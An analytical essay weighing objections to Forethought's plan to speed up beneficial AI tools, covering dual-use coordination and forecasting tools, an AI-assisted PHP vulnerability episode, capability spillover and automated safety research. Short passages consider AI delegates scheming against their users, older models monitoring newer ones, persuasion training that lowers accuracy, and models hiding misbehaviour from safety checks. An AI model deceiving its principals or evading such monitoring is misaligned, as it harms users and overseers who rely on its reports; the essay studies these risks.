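# Objections to Speeding Up Beneficial AI Applications First: Dual Use, Capability Spillover and Feasibility

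## What does the proposal ask for, and what must be true for it to work?

Differential acceleration means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that increase it, so that protection arrives first. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published on 14 March 2025 by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, proposes a version of this strategy for artificial intelligence. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest driver of existential risk today, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. They also think AI could provide much of the help people will need to manage that risk, such as better forecasts, better agreements between rivals and faster AI safety research. They advise building those tools early instead of waiting for them to appear.

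### Base models and applications

A base model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers use to build many different products. An AI application applies such a model to a particular task through added data, further training, software or an interface. Examples include ChatGPT and the AI coding program Cursor. Some AI products aren't built on a base model. DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaGo from the start only to play Go.

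In a podcast interview about the proposal, Vaintrob described the steps in creating an AI application. Somebody trains a model with certain underlying capabilities, somebody builds it into a system that performs well on a task and then into a product that people can download or subscribe to, and people then have to use it. Vaintrob thinks the capabilities often exist for at least months before anyone can use them in a finished product, and that much of this delay is unnecessary. Vaintrob is quite happy for start-ups to build what people in the industry jokingly call "wrappers" around someone else's model, as long as the wrappers work.

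The proposal depends heavily on that claim about delay. Vaintrob supported it mostly with impressions of the start-up market, where by this account 80 or 90 per cent of a recent class at the incubator Y Combinator worked on AI and founders still had more openings than they could fill. This is some evidence of slack in the market as a whole, but little evidence of how long any particular protective tool has gone unbuilt.

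### Three groups of tools

Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems, help people find out what is true or likely. A forecasting system with a long record of good predictions could give a government advance warning of a technology, and two rivals who both trusted the system could at least plan from the same expectations.

Coordination tools help people reach and keep agreements. Vaintrob's example is automated negotiation. Human negotiators can start over only a few times, because each round takes so much research and discussion, and organisers often limit the number of parties to keep the process manageable. With automated negotiation, each party would have an AI delegate that has been given its preferences and told what it may disclose. The delegates would reject and amend a huge number of draft agreements, then propose one for the human representatives to accept or refuse. More rounds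 should allow more complicated bargains that offer everyone more. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI companies and states could use such tools to find alternatives to racing each other, though they acknowledge that some coordination tools could also help a small clique seize power.

Risk-targeted tools address a specific danger. Vaintrob called this "sort of a cop-out cluster", because it includes whatever the people already working on a risk would most like to automate. The leading example is safety research, including alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. If safety research is automated early enough relative to AI research (the work of designing and improving AI systems), safety techniques might keep pace with the systems they have to control. A task that looked impossible in the time available could then require only enough computing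 power.

The grouping is based on a simple picture of what people must do in a crisis: see the problem, agree on a response, and carry it out. Vaintrob left out AI for medicine and for tutoring children on that basis, though Vaintrob thought both were probably beneficial.

### Four levers

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt set aside learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architecture, because progress there is usually too general to favour one application over another. They look for leverage in the later steps that bring a model to users, or in inputs that can be directed at a chosen task.

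The first request is for task data and evaluations. A developer training a model to forecast can't easily test it on past events, because the base model has probably read about the outcomes. With time-stamped records, the developer can withhold everything after a certain date and check the model's predictions against what followed. Vaintrob suggests obscure material, such as events in a small city that nobody reports elsewhere, since big world events leave traces all over the training data. A reliable score for the task also helps, because developers can train against it automatically, as DeepMind did when AlphaGo played itself, and because they like to beat each other's scores. A benchmark for negotiation tools could support both training and competition.

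Another way to speed up an application is to add scaffolding (software around a model that might break a task into steps or connect the model to other programs) and train the model further on specialised data. For instance, a team could train an existing base model further on forecasting questions. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 paper by the research group Epoch AI which found that such improvements could match the effect of using 5 to 30 times as much computing power in the original training. These gains may not last, because the next base model may do as well without any help. According to the proposal, a temporary boost can still be worth having if it comes during a critical period, or if people use the improved tool to gather data and build the next one sooner.

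The proposal also covers the allocation of computing power. While humans do the research, changing a field's direction means recruiting and persuading researchers. Once AI systems do much of the research, a company may be able to change direction by moving part of its computing budget. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want to persuade company leaders and governments in advance, so that fields such as safety research are among the first to get large amounts of automated research.

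The last lever is adoption, which has little to do with AI as such. Some people cannot or will not use tools that already work. For example, a policymaker may need privacy and security guarantees that the commercial product lacks, and somebody could build a version that has them. In other cases, a better interface or a trusted brand might be enough. Vaintrob also liked the idea of an advance commitment, in which a funder promises to pay the maker of a fact-checking tool if enough people use it.

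### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, of Forethought, think a key application may be sped up by only weeks or months if it is obviously lucrative, and by many months or even years if it is hard to envision or poorly rewarded. They do not expect to gain decades, and they concede in an appendix that market forces could cancel part of the speed-up. They still think it is worth trying because capabilities can change considerably in a few months of rapid progress, and a small boost could make a protective capability arrive before the danger it addresses.

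A little notation makes this second argument easier to examine. Say a danger arrives at date *D*. Without any push, the tool that answers it becomes usable at date *T*, and its intended users come to rely on it after a further adoption delay, *a*. A deliberate push makes the tool usable earlier by *g*, the months gained. Protection comes first if

*T* − *g* + *a* < *D*.

The push reverses the order only if the danger arrives during the *g* months just before the tool would have come into use anyway. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any point in a five-year period containing those months, gaining three months has a one-in-twenty chance of reversing the order. If the period is only one year, the chance rises to one in four. So by shortening this period, faster progress makes a small speed-up more valuable, provided it does not also shrink the speed-up. These figures are illustrative,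 as the proposal gives no estimate of the chance.

Timing matters as well as order. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add in a footnote that a capability has to arrive early enough for people to build the further systems that depend on it. A tool that arrives after the danger still shortens the period of exposure. Vaintrob imagined negotiators working on a treaty with AI tools whose next big improvement would, by default, come in a month. Having that improvement now, during the talks, could help a great deal.

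### Who should do it

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps around 30 per cent of people in the existential risk field should now make speeding up beneficial AI applications a focus, and that more than half could reasonably be working on related projects by the time the applications are "a big deal". Both figures are judgements, not calculations. Their reasons are that the area is under-explored for its importance, that a person who improves an AI tool can direct far more labour than their own, and that many people can contribute in parallel, whereas people doing political work tend to compete for a few important opportunities to exert influence. They also recommend that people reorganise existing work so that AI can take it over, for example by documenting what good work looks like, and plan for strategies that would need absurd amounts of human labour today.

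Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also argues that speeding up a technology needs less agreement than slowing it down. Any one group can start work on hastening a technology, and a breakthrough by one group is enough. Delaying it therefore requires restraining every capable developer, and where large profits are at stake, discouraging one investor may just leave room for another. Advocates of delay also come into conflict with people who are earnestly trying to build things, while almost everyone can support a beneficial application.

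### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), reached a similar position from doubts about bans. He argued that governments probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with something like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence the pace of different technologies and perhaps their sequence. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this policy "differential technological development". In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom also wanted to speed up superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because it could help with other risks. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes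 on Differential Technological Development*, suspected that few people would still want to do so.

The policy assumes that people can influence the order in which technologies are invented. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argued that they often can, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another. People did not have to begin long sea voyages before they had vaccines, and developing vaccines first would have prevented enormous epidemics in the Americas.

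The preprint *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to public policy, with research funders, regulators and companies in mind. It used clean energy as a precedent and distinguished three kinds of technology worth advancing: safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself; defensive technologies, which reduce its risks without altering it; and substitutes, which provide similar benefits at less risk. The original abstract proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues had changed this to "one lens" for generating policy options, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name altogether.

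In late November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He called his philosophy d/acc, which Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, spelled out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Decentralization and democracy matter to him as much as defence does. He wants protection that does not rely on giving more power to a central authority, because that authority is often itself the source of the danger. The criticism he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who replied that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, building beneficial technologies is not enough and somebody must slow the harmful ones. He went on to discuss legal liability and a standby capacity to cut the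 world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that the essay also inspired a programme for defensive start-ups at the incubator Entrepreneur First. That strand is called def/acc, for defensive acceleration.

Forethought describes its proposal as def/acc narrowed to AI and existential risk. It distinguishes applications from paradigms, its term for the underlying ways of building AI. Favouring a safer paradigm might mean backing agents built from language models and scaffolding, which people can inspect fairly easily, over agents trained end to end. Forethought thinks this approach is promising and could have longer-lasting effects. But rich companies tend to develop the dominant paradigms, so promoting a rival is expensive, and pushing a paradigm may affect overall AI progress more than pushing an application does.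 The boundary between the two is blurry, because one generation's application sometimes becomes the foundation of the next.

The 2025 proposal described most of its tools in a line or two. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Forethought published more concrete sketches. The overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), includes a tracker that shows how reliable a speaker's past statements on a topic have been, a forecasting service that works like a web search, and monitoring systems that confirm compliance with a deal without revealing the secrets they examine. Judging by its title, a companion piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, has a narrower aim than coordination technology in general.

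### Five conditions

The case for a deliberate push depends on all of the following.

1. The tools protect more than they harm. Many of them have dual use, which means that they serve harmful purposes as well as protective ones, so the balance depends on who gets hold of them and what those people want.
2. The benefit outweighs any speed-up of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Work on a beneficial tool may cause capability spillover, or progress in general AI capability, and this could bring *D* forward along with *T*.
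3. People can advance the tools separately from base models. If forecasting improves only when base models improve, a project devoted to forecasting has nothing to accelerate.
4. A push brings the tools sooner than the market would have. Otherwise *g* is zero, however good the tools turn out to be.
5. The right people use them in time. A treaty-verification system may work perfectly in March and still protect nobody in June, if the governments concerned will not trust it until the following year.

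## Could the tools do as much harm as good?

Many of the proposed tools would work equally well for people with bad aims. For example, an AI auditor could monitor a treaty between two rival states. Each state would let the auditor examine its secret records, the auditor would report only whether both had kept the agreement, and its operator would then delete the records. Two cement manufacturers that had agreed to keep prices high could use the same service.

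### Coordination tools

Cartels often break down because each member can profit by secretly undercutting the others. Confidential monitoring would let members detect the cheating without exposing the cartel to the authorities. Cheap automated arbitration could also help criminals. Lawful businesses can already sue over a broken contract, whereas criminals have to rely on reputation and threats. A private arbitrator that releases payments automatically may therefore be worth more to criminals than to anyone else.

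People planning a coup have to find out who would join without approaching someone who would report them. A confidential mediator could collect each officer's terms and reveal the names only once enough had agreed. AI could also make coups easier without coordination tools. Plotters usually need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that did those people's work would weaken that safeguard.

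Forethought conceded in April 2026 that speeding up coordination technology indiscriminately is risky because it could, for example, help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. It also worried that people might behave worse once automated enforcement replaced the social ties that reward decency. It proposed speeding up only "defense-favoured" designs, which help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm. But it wasn't yet confident which designs those are, and had seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

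Some of its sketches look fairly safe. In one, an AI facilitator interviews the members of a group, maps where they agree, and proposes a next step for everyone to approve or reject. There isn't much to abuse if the whole group can see how the facilitator reached its proposal. In another, an oversight body gives an AI system access to a public institution's internal records inside a closed environment. The system compares the records with the institution's public statements, and outsiders see its findings but not the records. Forethought suggests this might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which faults in an IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Such a tool makes secret wrongdoing harder, but false alarms could ruin the reputation of a department with ordinary levels of error.

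Whether other sketches do harm depends on who has access. A program that finds loopholes in a constitution is useful both to people who want to close them and to people who want to exploit them, so Forethought would distribute it widely. Automated matchmaking, which searches for people with compatible aims, is a harder case. If the system exposes people's wishes, governments and companies can use it for surveillance, but if it hides them, criminals can use it to find each other. Forethought isn't sure how to resolve this.

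Choosing safe designs is difficult because confidentiality is both the most dangerous feature and one of the most valuable. AI companies and states that don't trust each other will not reveal their secrets in an open meeting. A strict preference for transparent tools could therefore exclude the ones that rivals in an AI race would most need.

Forethought also argues that somebody will almost certainly build coordination technology anyway, with less thought for the risks, and that people who start early can influence which versions appear and how widely they spread. This is a good reason to work on the tools' design but a weaker reason to speed up their development, because a better design may protect people even if it arrives no sooner.

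### AI delegates as a target

All these abuses begin with a person who wants to do harm. A reader who commented on Forethought's sketches suggested that AI delegates could also be misaligned and pursue goals of their own, or that an outsider might manipulate them. If delegates negotiate for people, settle their disputes, monitor their deals and store their preferences, then anything that controls the delegates has a great deal of influence.

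A defender of the idea agreed that models scheming against their users was a serious concern but worried more about manipulation, at least for now. Many coordination tools could work with models not much stronger than current ones, while a model would need to be considerably more capable to scheme effectively.

The critic replied that coordination tools are supposed to matter most during a period of explosive AI progress, which is also when scheming becomes a realistic danger, and asked whether negotiators would still be using Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, once Opus 6 or 8 was available. The defender thought this plausible, and added that negotiators could also run old, cheap models in parallel and investigate any discrepancies. The defender admitted that serious misalignment would be a problem if nobody was tracking it.

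Running older models in parallel would catch some failures. For instance, an older model could flag that a delegate had disclosed something its client wanted to keep secret. But people hope automated negotiation will find bargains too complicated for them to find themselves, and some of those may also be too complicated for the older model to assess. The two models' assessments would then often differ, and somebody would have to decide which differences mattered. Models with similar training may also be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

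Another argument in the exchange was that strong misaligned systems might find it easy to cooperate with weaker, obedient ones. Even without that advantage, moving more of society's agreements into software gives attackers more ways in, as digital banking did for computer criminals. On this view, people are probably safer if the computers near nuclear weapons are primitive rather than modern.

### Epistemic tools

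Even a highly accurate forecasting system could do a lot of harm. If an authoritarian government had exclusive use of one, it could learn which opponents to fear and when to move against them, and might use this to make its hold on power permanent. It would not have to mislead the public, who might never find out that the system existed. Giving the opposition the same system would reduce the government's advantage but perhaps not remove it, because the government could use far more computing power to answer its questions.

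Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) focuses on two other dangers, both of which become more pressing as AI systems do more of the work of building epistemic tools.

One risk, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment, is that a powerful tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without anyone detecting it. Forecasting has a fairly good measure of quality because most questions eventually get an answer. Conceptual research has no such answers to check against, and people are bad at telling whether an explanation has clarified a problem or merely satisfied them. If developers train a system on users' ratings, it may become extremely good at satisfying people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

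A subtle error in the reasoning people rely on could have grave results. Forethought imagines such an error leading people to hand the future over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat ones that are. Using AI judges to assess the tools may not help, since errors in the early judges could grow as developers use each system to train or assess the next.

Experimental evidence indicates that AI models can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 participants discussed political issues with AI models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to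 27 per cent more persuasive. Increasing model size or tailoring arguments to the individual had smaller effects. The successful methods worked by getting models to supply more information, and where they increased persuasion they also reduced factual accuracy.

This is a problem for the proposal, which relies partly on further training as a cheap way to improve an existing model, because a political campaign could use the same method. But these researchers deliberately trained models to persuade, so their results don't show that an honest fact-checking tool would become less accurate over time. The results do suggest that people can find a less accurate argument more convincing, which would make users' approval a poor safeguard.

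The other danger is trust lock-in, in which people keep trusting a tool after better ones have appeared, or trust one that never deserved it. People adopt tools they trust, and this adoption leads others to trust them too. Someone with an agenda could exploit this by presenting a manipulative product as neutral. Forethought thinks a more likely case is a mediocre product that arrives early and, for commercial reasons, recommends itself over its rivals.

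Misinformation trackers are especially exposed to this. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. Once AI systems can do most of the development, the main requirement will be computing power, which irresponsible organisations can also buy. Forethought therefore recommends tools that outsiders can audit. It also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money publish evaluations of other people's tools, which should cost less than building their own.

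Forethought doubts that a deliberate push would make lock-in worse, because some tool will be first anyway, and it may be bad if the people who worry about misplaced trust let others get there first. That seems right, but a developer who hurries to be first has less time to check whether the tool is trustworthy, and if it isn't, its early lead will make it harder to replace.

### The PHP flaws

Cybersecurity offers better evidence about dual use than negotiation or forecasting, because attackers and defenders already use AI. Anyone who discovers a flaw in a program can help to fix it or use it to break in. Fixing it usually takes longer, because the maintainers have to write, test and publish a patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. An attacker needs only a working method and an unpatched computer. But defenders can look for flaws before anyone attacks, and a good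 patch removes a flaw permanently.

A case from October 2026 shows that AI tools can do both good and harm. It involved PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. AI-assisted researchers turned a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks after Calif, using models from both Google and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

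OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how maintainers, researchers and security companies worked for two months to prepare a response to flaws in PHP before the public knew about them. They planned to get fixes to the biggest web hosts first and release them to everyone on 21 October, but news of the flaws got out early. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported two critical flaws with no patch available and emergency fixes on the way. The EU's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and websites across the internet went down. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, called the process a model of cooperation in some ways but said it broke down at the critical moment.

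Some attackers acted before the leak became a public emergency. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch, and reported mass activity soon after the patch's release. Whittaker suggested that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the bugs themselves.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on 26 October that the mass break-ins many people expected had not happened. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. Attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

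Three days later, Greig (2026) wrote in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another firm, Dream, described 24 compromised firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream blamed a Chinese group and found signs that the attackers had used AI products, including Anthropic's Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. In December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

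OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Wiz found them again within weeks, which suggests that capable attackers would have found them before long. If defenders had found nothing, they would then have had no patch. But AI also helped turn bugs that had been harmless in practice into dangerous ones, and the defenders' own leak revealed where to look. The limited damage doesn't settle whether AI helped or hurt, because it was partly due to luck. As Whittaker pointed out, the flaws were difficult to exploit, and the next ones may be easier.

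Repair was the slow part, and at the end of October millions of websites and servers were still unpatched. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the PHP language, was receiving more bug reports without gaining contributors to deal with them. If AI tools make flaws much easier to find but don't help the people who fix and install software, defenders could be worse off even when they find every flaw first. OpenAI responded with a plan for future cases, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. The plan sets out five stages for fixing flaws that AI finds, and lets maintainers decide who learns about the flaws first.

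### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access means controlling who can use AI models with strong cyber capabilities, so that defenders gain an advantage. Its proponents argue that refusing access to everyone can help attackers, who may use open models slightly behind the frontier, steal better ones or develop their own, while law-abiding defenders go without.

How tightly developers should restrict a model depends on how dangerous its capabilities are. They can release a model with modest capabilities openly and help defenders adopt it. For a riskier model, they can check who their customers are, limit particular functions and monitor use. They can reserve the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would let users mount attacks as powerful as a state's, for a few carefully vetted defenders.

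Proponents have sketched four schemes along these lines:

- Start-ups and established suppliers that protect critical infrastructure get early access and financial support.
- A large number of approved security researchers get monitored access to dual-use functions so that they can improve open-source software.
- A small group of companies whose work protects many others gets new capabilities first and experiments with them quickly.
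- A government or developer keeps a very powerful system to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences.

Tighter restrictions keep out more defenders as well as more attackers. A hospital with outdated computers and no security team might never qualify for direct access, and wouldn't know how to use it. Several of these schemes therefore favour people whose work protects others. A researcher who fixes a flaw in widely used software can also protect the hospital, provided the hospital installs the update.

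OpenAI tried something similar in 2026. Its Patch the Planet initiative funded audits of open-source software, and the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak security programme for defenders with few resources. The PHP discovery is substantial, but it's unclear how much restricted access contributed to it. Krazit writes that Patch the Planet gave open-source projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. But Constantin reports that Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If Calif is right, the defenders' lead came from money, expertise and the decision to look, and attackers could have used the same model.

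Attackers have their own AI systems in any case. In *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, Bosch (2026) reported on 4 December that US officials believed intruders had used ARTEX, an AI-powered cybersecurity framework. The intrusions involved systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

### What tips the balance

A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they can act on it. The large web hosts could use theirs because they had staff to act on a private warning. An organisation that takes a year to install updates gains little from a warning two months early, and supplying warnings faster won't change that.

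With epistemic and coordination tools, more depends on whether checking is easier than deceiving. Testing whether a proposed agreement would concentrate power often takes less work than devising a good agreement that wouldn't. This favours defenders as long as they can see the proposal and know what to test for, so deceivers will try to hide or disguise the harmful part. The victims of a cartel or a coup have strong reasons to stop it, but they have to find out and organise in time, which may require coordination tools of their own.

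By this standard, a forecasting system with a public record is a much better candidate for acceleration than a confidential matchmaking service. The treaty auditor is a harder case, because outsiders can't see the records it examines. But the two states can announce that the treaty exists, publish its terms and let outsiders inspect the auditor's code. The cement manufacturers can't announce their agreement, so an auditor that works only for published agreements would be little use to them.

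## Would building the tools speed up frontier AI, and can the two be separated?

Building a tool that protects far more than it harms could still be a mistake if the work also brought dangerous AI closer. This kind of capability spillover happens most directly through benchmarks and training data. Suppose a charity publishes a hundred thousand forecasting questions with their answers so that developers can train better forecasting tools. A frontier company could freely train its next base model on them too. A model that learns to weigh conflicting news reports may also get better at weighing other evidence, including the results of machine-learning experiments.

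Forethought concentrates on two other routes. A successful application can add to excitement about AI and attract investment, some of which will pay for frontier models. Automating research in one field may also produce methods that help to automate it in another. But work on applications also slows frontier AI, because talented people who are building a negotiation tool aren't building frontier models. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small for tools as far from core AI research as negotiation software, though it doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

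For tools with a larger effect, Forethought compares the benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. In the notation used earlier, a push that makes a tool usable *g* months sooner might also bring the danger forward by some amount *s*. Protection then comes first if

*T* − *g* + *a* < *D* − *s*.

The tool still arrives earlier relative to the danger as long as *g* is larger than *s*. But everyone else preparing for the danger loses *s* of preparation time, including legislators and treaty negotiators who get no help from the tool. Forethought acknowledges that people disagree about how bad this loss is. It also expects going without beneficial applications to do more harm as AI drives more of what happens in the world.

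### Do small gains compound?

The argument goes back to a 2023 dispute about safety research. Critics said that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that other methods worked nearly as well and that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought that safety research generally accounts for a small part of AI progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up.

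*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the AI start-up Conjecture, answered that if progress is exponential, a little extra capability now becomes a lot later. The post also warned that if every alignment researcher reasoned like Christiano, their contributions would quickly add up. Its main example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason step by step. By the post's account, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew about it for several years before AI companies started training models to use it. One commenter doubted this and thought the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it.

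Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that compounding makes no difference in an exponential model, and that a gain brings AI progress forward by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

Let *C* be capability, growing at a rate *k*, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*. A one-off gain of a fraction *f* multiplies *C* by 1 + *f*. The absolute difference from the old curve then keeps growing, which is what makes the compounding argument tempting. But capability reaches every later threshold earlier by the same amount of time,

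ln(1 + *f*) / *k*.

If capability doubles every year, *k* is about 0.69 and a 1 per cent gain makes each threshold arrive about five days earlier. The shift is the same whether the gain comes one year or ten years before the threshold. The post's graph showed a "small" increase bringing catastrophe much closer, but commenters pointed out that the increase was about a doubling of capability.

Early gains do count for more if growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, as might happen if better AI greatly speeds up AI research. In a simple model of this kind, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², and capability would become infinite after some remaining time *R*. Real capability can't do that, so the model must fail at some point, but until then a gain of *f* brings later thresholds forward by

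*R* × *f* / (1 + *f*).

A gain of 1 per cent is worth about 36 days if ten years remain and less than four days if one year remains.

Shah's rule works here too, as it does whenever the pace of progress depends only on the current level of capability. A gain is worth more early on because the field is slower then, and would have needed 36 days to make that 1 per cent by itself. The rule fails if the gain also changes the pace in some other way, as hype might. Suppose excitement about an application permanently raised *k* by 1 per cent in the exponential model. A threshold five years away would come about 18 days sooner, and one ten years away about 36 days sooner. So the compounding argument is much stronger for work that attracts lasting investment than for work that only makes a model slightly better.

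There is little evidence about which model is right. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance didn't seem to affect the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This fits exponential growth better than hyperbolic growth, but the dataset was small and the commenter did no rigorous statistical analysis.

Some progress also depends on slow processes such as building up computing power and training researchers. In the comments on the post, Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would shorten the timeline by only half a year. If a year shortly before AI becomes dangerous is twice as useful for safety work as a year now, the half-year gained later would make up for the year lost now. He still thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since around GPT-3.

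Christiano also estimated the harm from spillover by multiplying three guesses. He guessed that safety researchers make up 1 to 10 per cent of AI researchers, and that if they ignore spillover, they advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. He also guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. On these figures, spillover cancels 1 to 10 per cent of the value of safety work. The second guess is the most contentious. If safety researchers advance capabilities as much as capabilities researchers do, the loss rises to between 10 and 100 per cent. One tenth is probably too high for negotiation software, but it could easily be too low for a system that automates research.

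### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. Using principal component analysis, they found the single combination of scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and used it as a measure of capability. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability.

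Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlations were 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, two tests of alignment with human preferences. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, and recommended that developers of new benchmarks measure and report the correlation.

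These results don't show that work on a safety tool advances the base model. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but teaching children to read doesn't make their feet grow. More capable models do better on MT-Bench, but training a model to do better on it may or may not make the model more capable in general. Testing this would require training a model for one task and measuring its other abilities before and after. The correlations are better evidence for a different worry, that performance on a specialised task mostly depends on the base model and leaves little for a specialist to add.

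A newer review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 safety benchmarks but didn't test whether they track general capability. It found that 81 per cent cover only known risks that the designers specified in advance, and that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which ignore how serious a failure is. It notes that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. The proposal recommends benchmarks as a way of speeding up tools, but if developers compete on a score that has little to do with safety, they may advance general capability without making AI safer.

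### Automated safety research

AI that can do safety research is one of the most important tools in the proposal and the hardest to separate from frontier AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as a sequence of choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Safety and capabilities researchers both follow this sequence, so an AI system that can plan and run an experiment on how a model represents dishonesty can probably also run one on how to train a model more cheaply.

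Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. An automated researcher can measure how much computing power a training method saves and try to increase the savings, but a method for making models honest may appear to work because the model has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

Suppose that, at the present pace, safety researchers need three more years to develop an adequate technique and dangerous AI is four years away. If automation makes safety research twice as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, the technique takes 18 months but dangerous AI arrives in 16, so the technique comes too late even though automation halved the time needed to develop it. If automation doubled the speed of both, the technique would still come first, but governments and other institutions would have half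 as long to prepare.

Supporters of the proposal can answer that AI companies will automate capabilities research anyway, and that safety research will fall further behind without a deliberate effort. This is a good argument for work that helps safety research in particular, but not for building better research agents in general. Chan and colleagues point out that existing tests of AI research ability mostly cover software engineering. They recommend more tests of tasks such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They also want companies to compare the productivity gains of safety teams with those of teams that train base models. It's not yet clear whether the gains differ. If they are equal, that would be a reason to give safety teams more computing power, which a company can do without improving its research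 agents.

### When a new model makes the tool obsolete

Progress in base models can also make a specialised tool obsolete. Forethought notes that deep learning did this to earlier generations of translation software. Next year's base model could do the same to a forecasting system built today.

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests two tests of whether such work will last. The first is whether it benefits from more computing power, since the "bitter lesson" is that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. For example, a team could have some AI systems write questions about tomorrow's news, others forecast the answers, and a third group check the forecasts against the next day's papers. More computing power would then produce more training data, whereas writing down the rules that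 good forecasters follow would rely on human expertise. The second test is whether AI companies already have strong reasons to do the work. Finnveden would avoid trying to improve AI agents in general, because companies will put huge effort into that anyway.

The 2025 proposal similarly advises people to aim for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and to prefer high-quality datasets to scaffolding that fits only one model.

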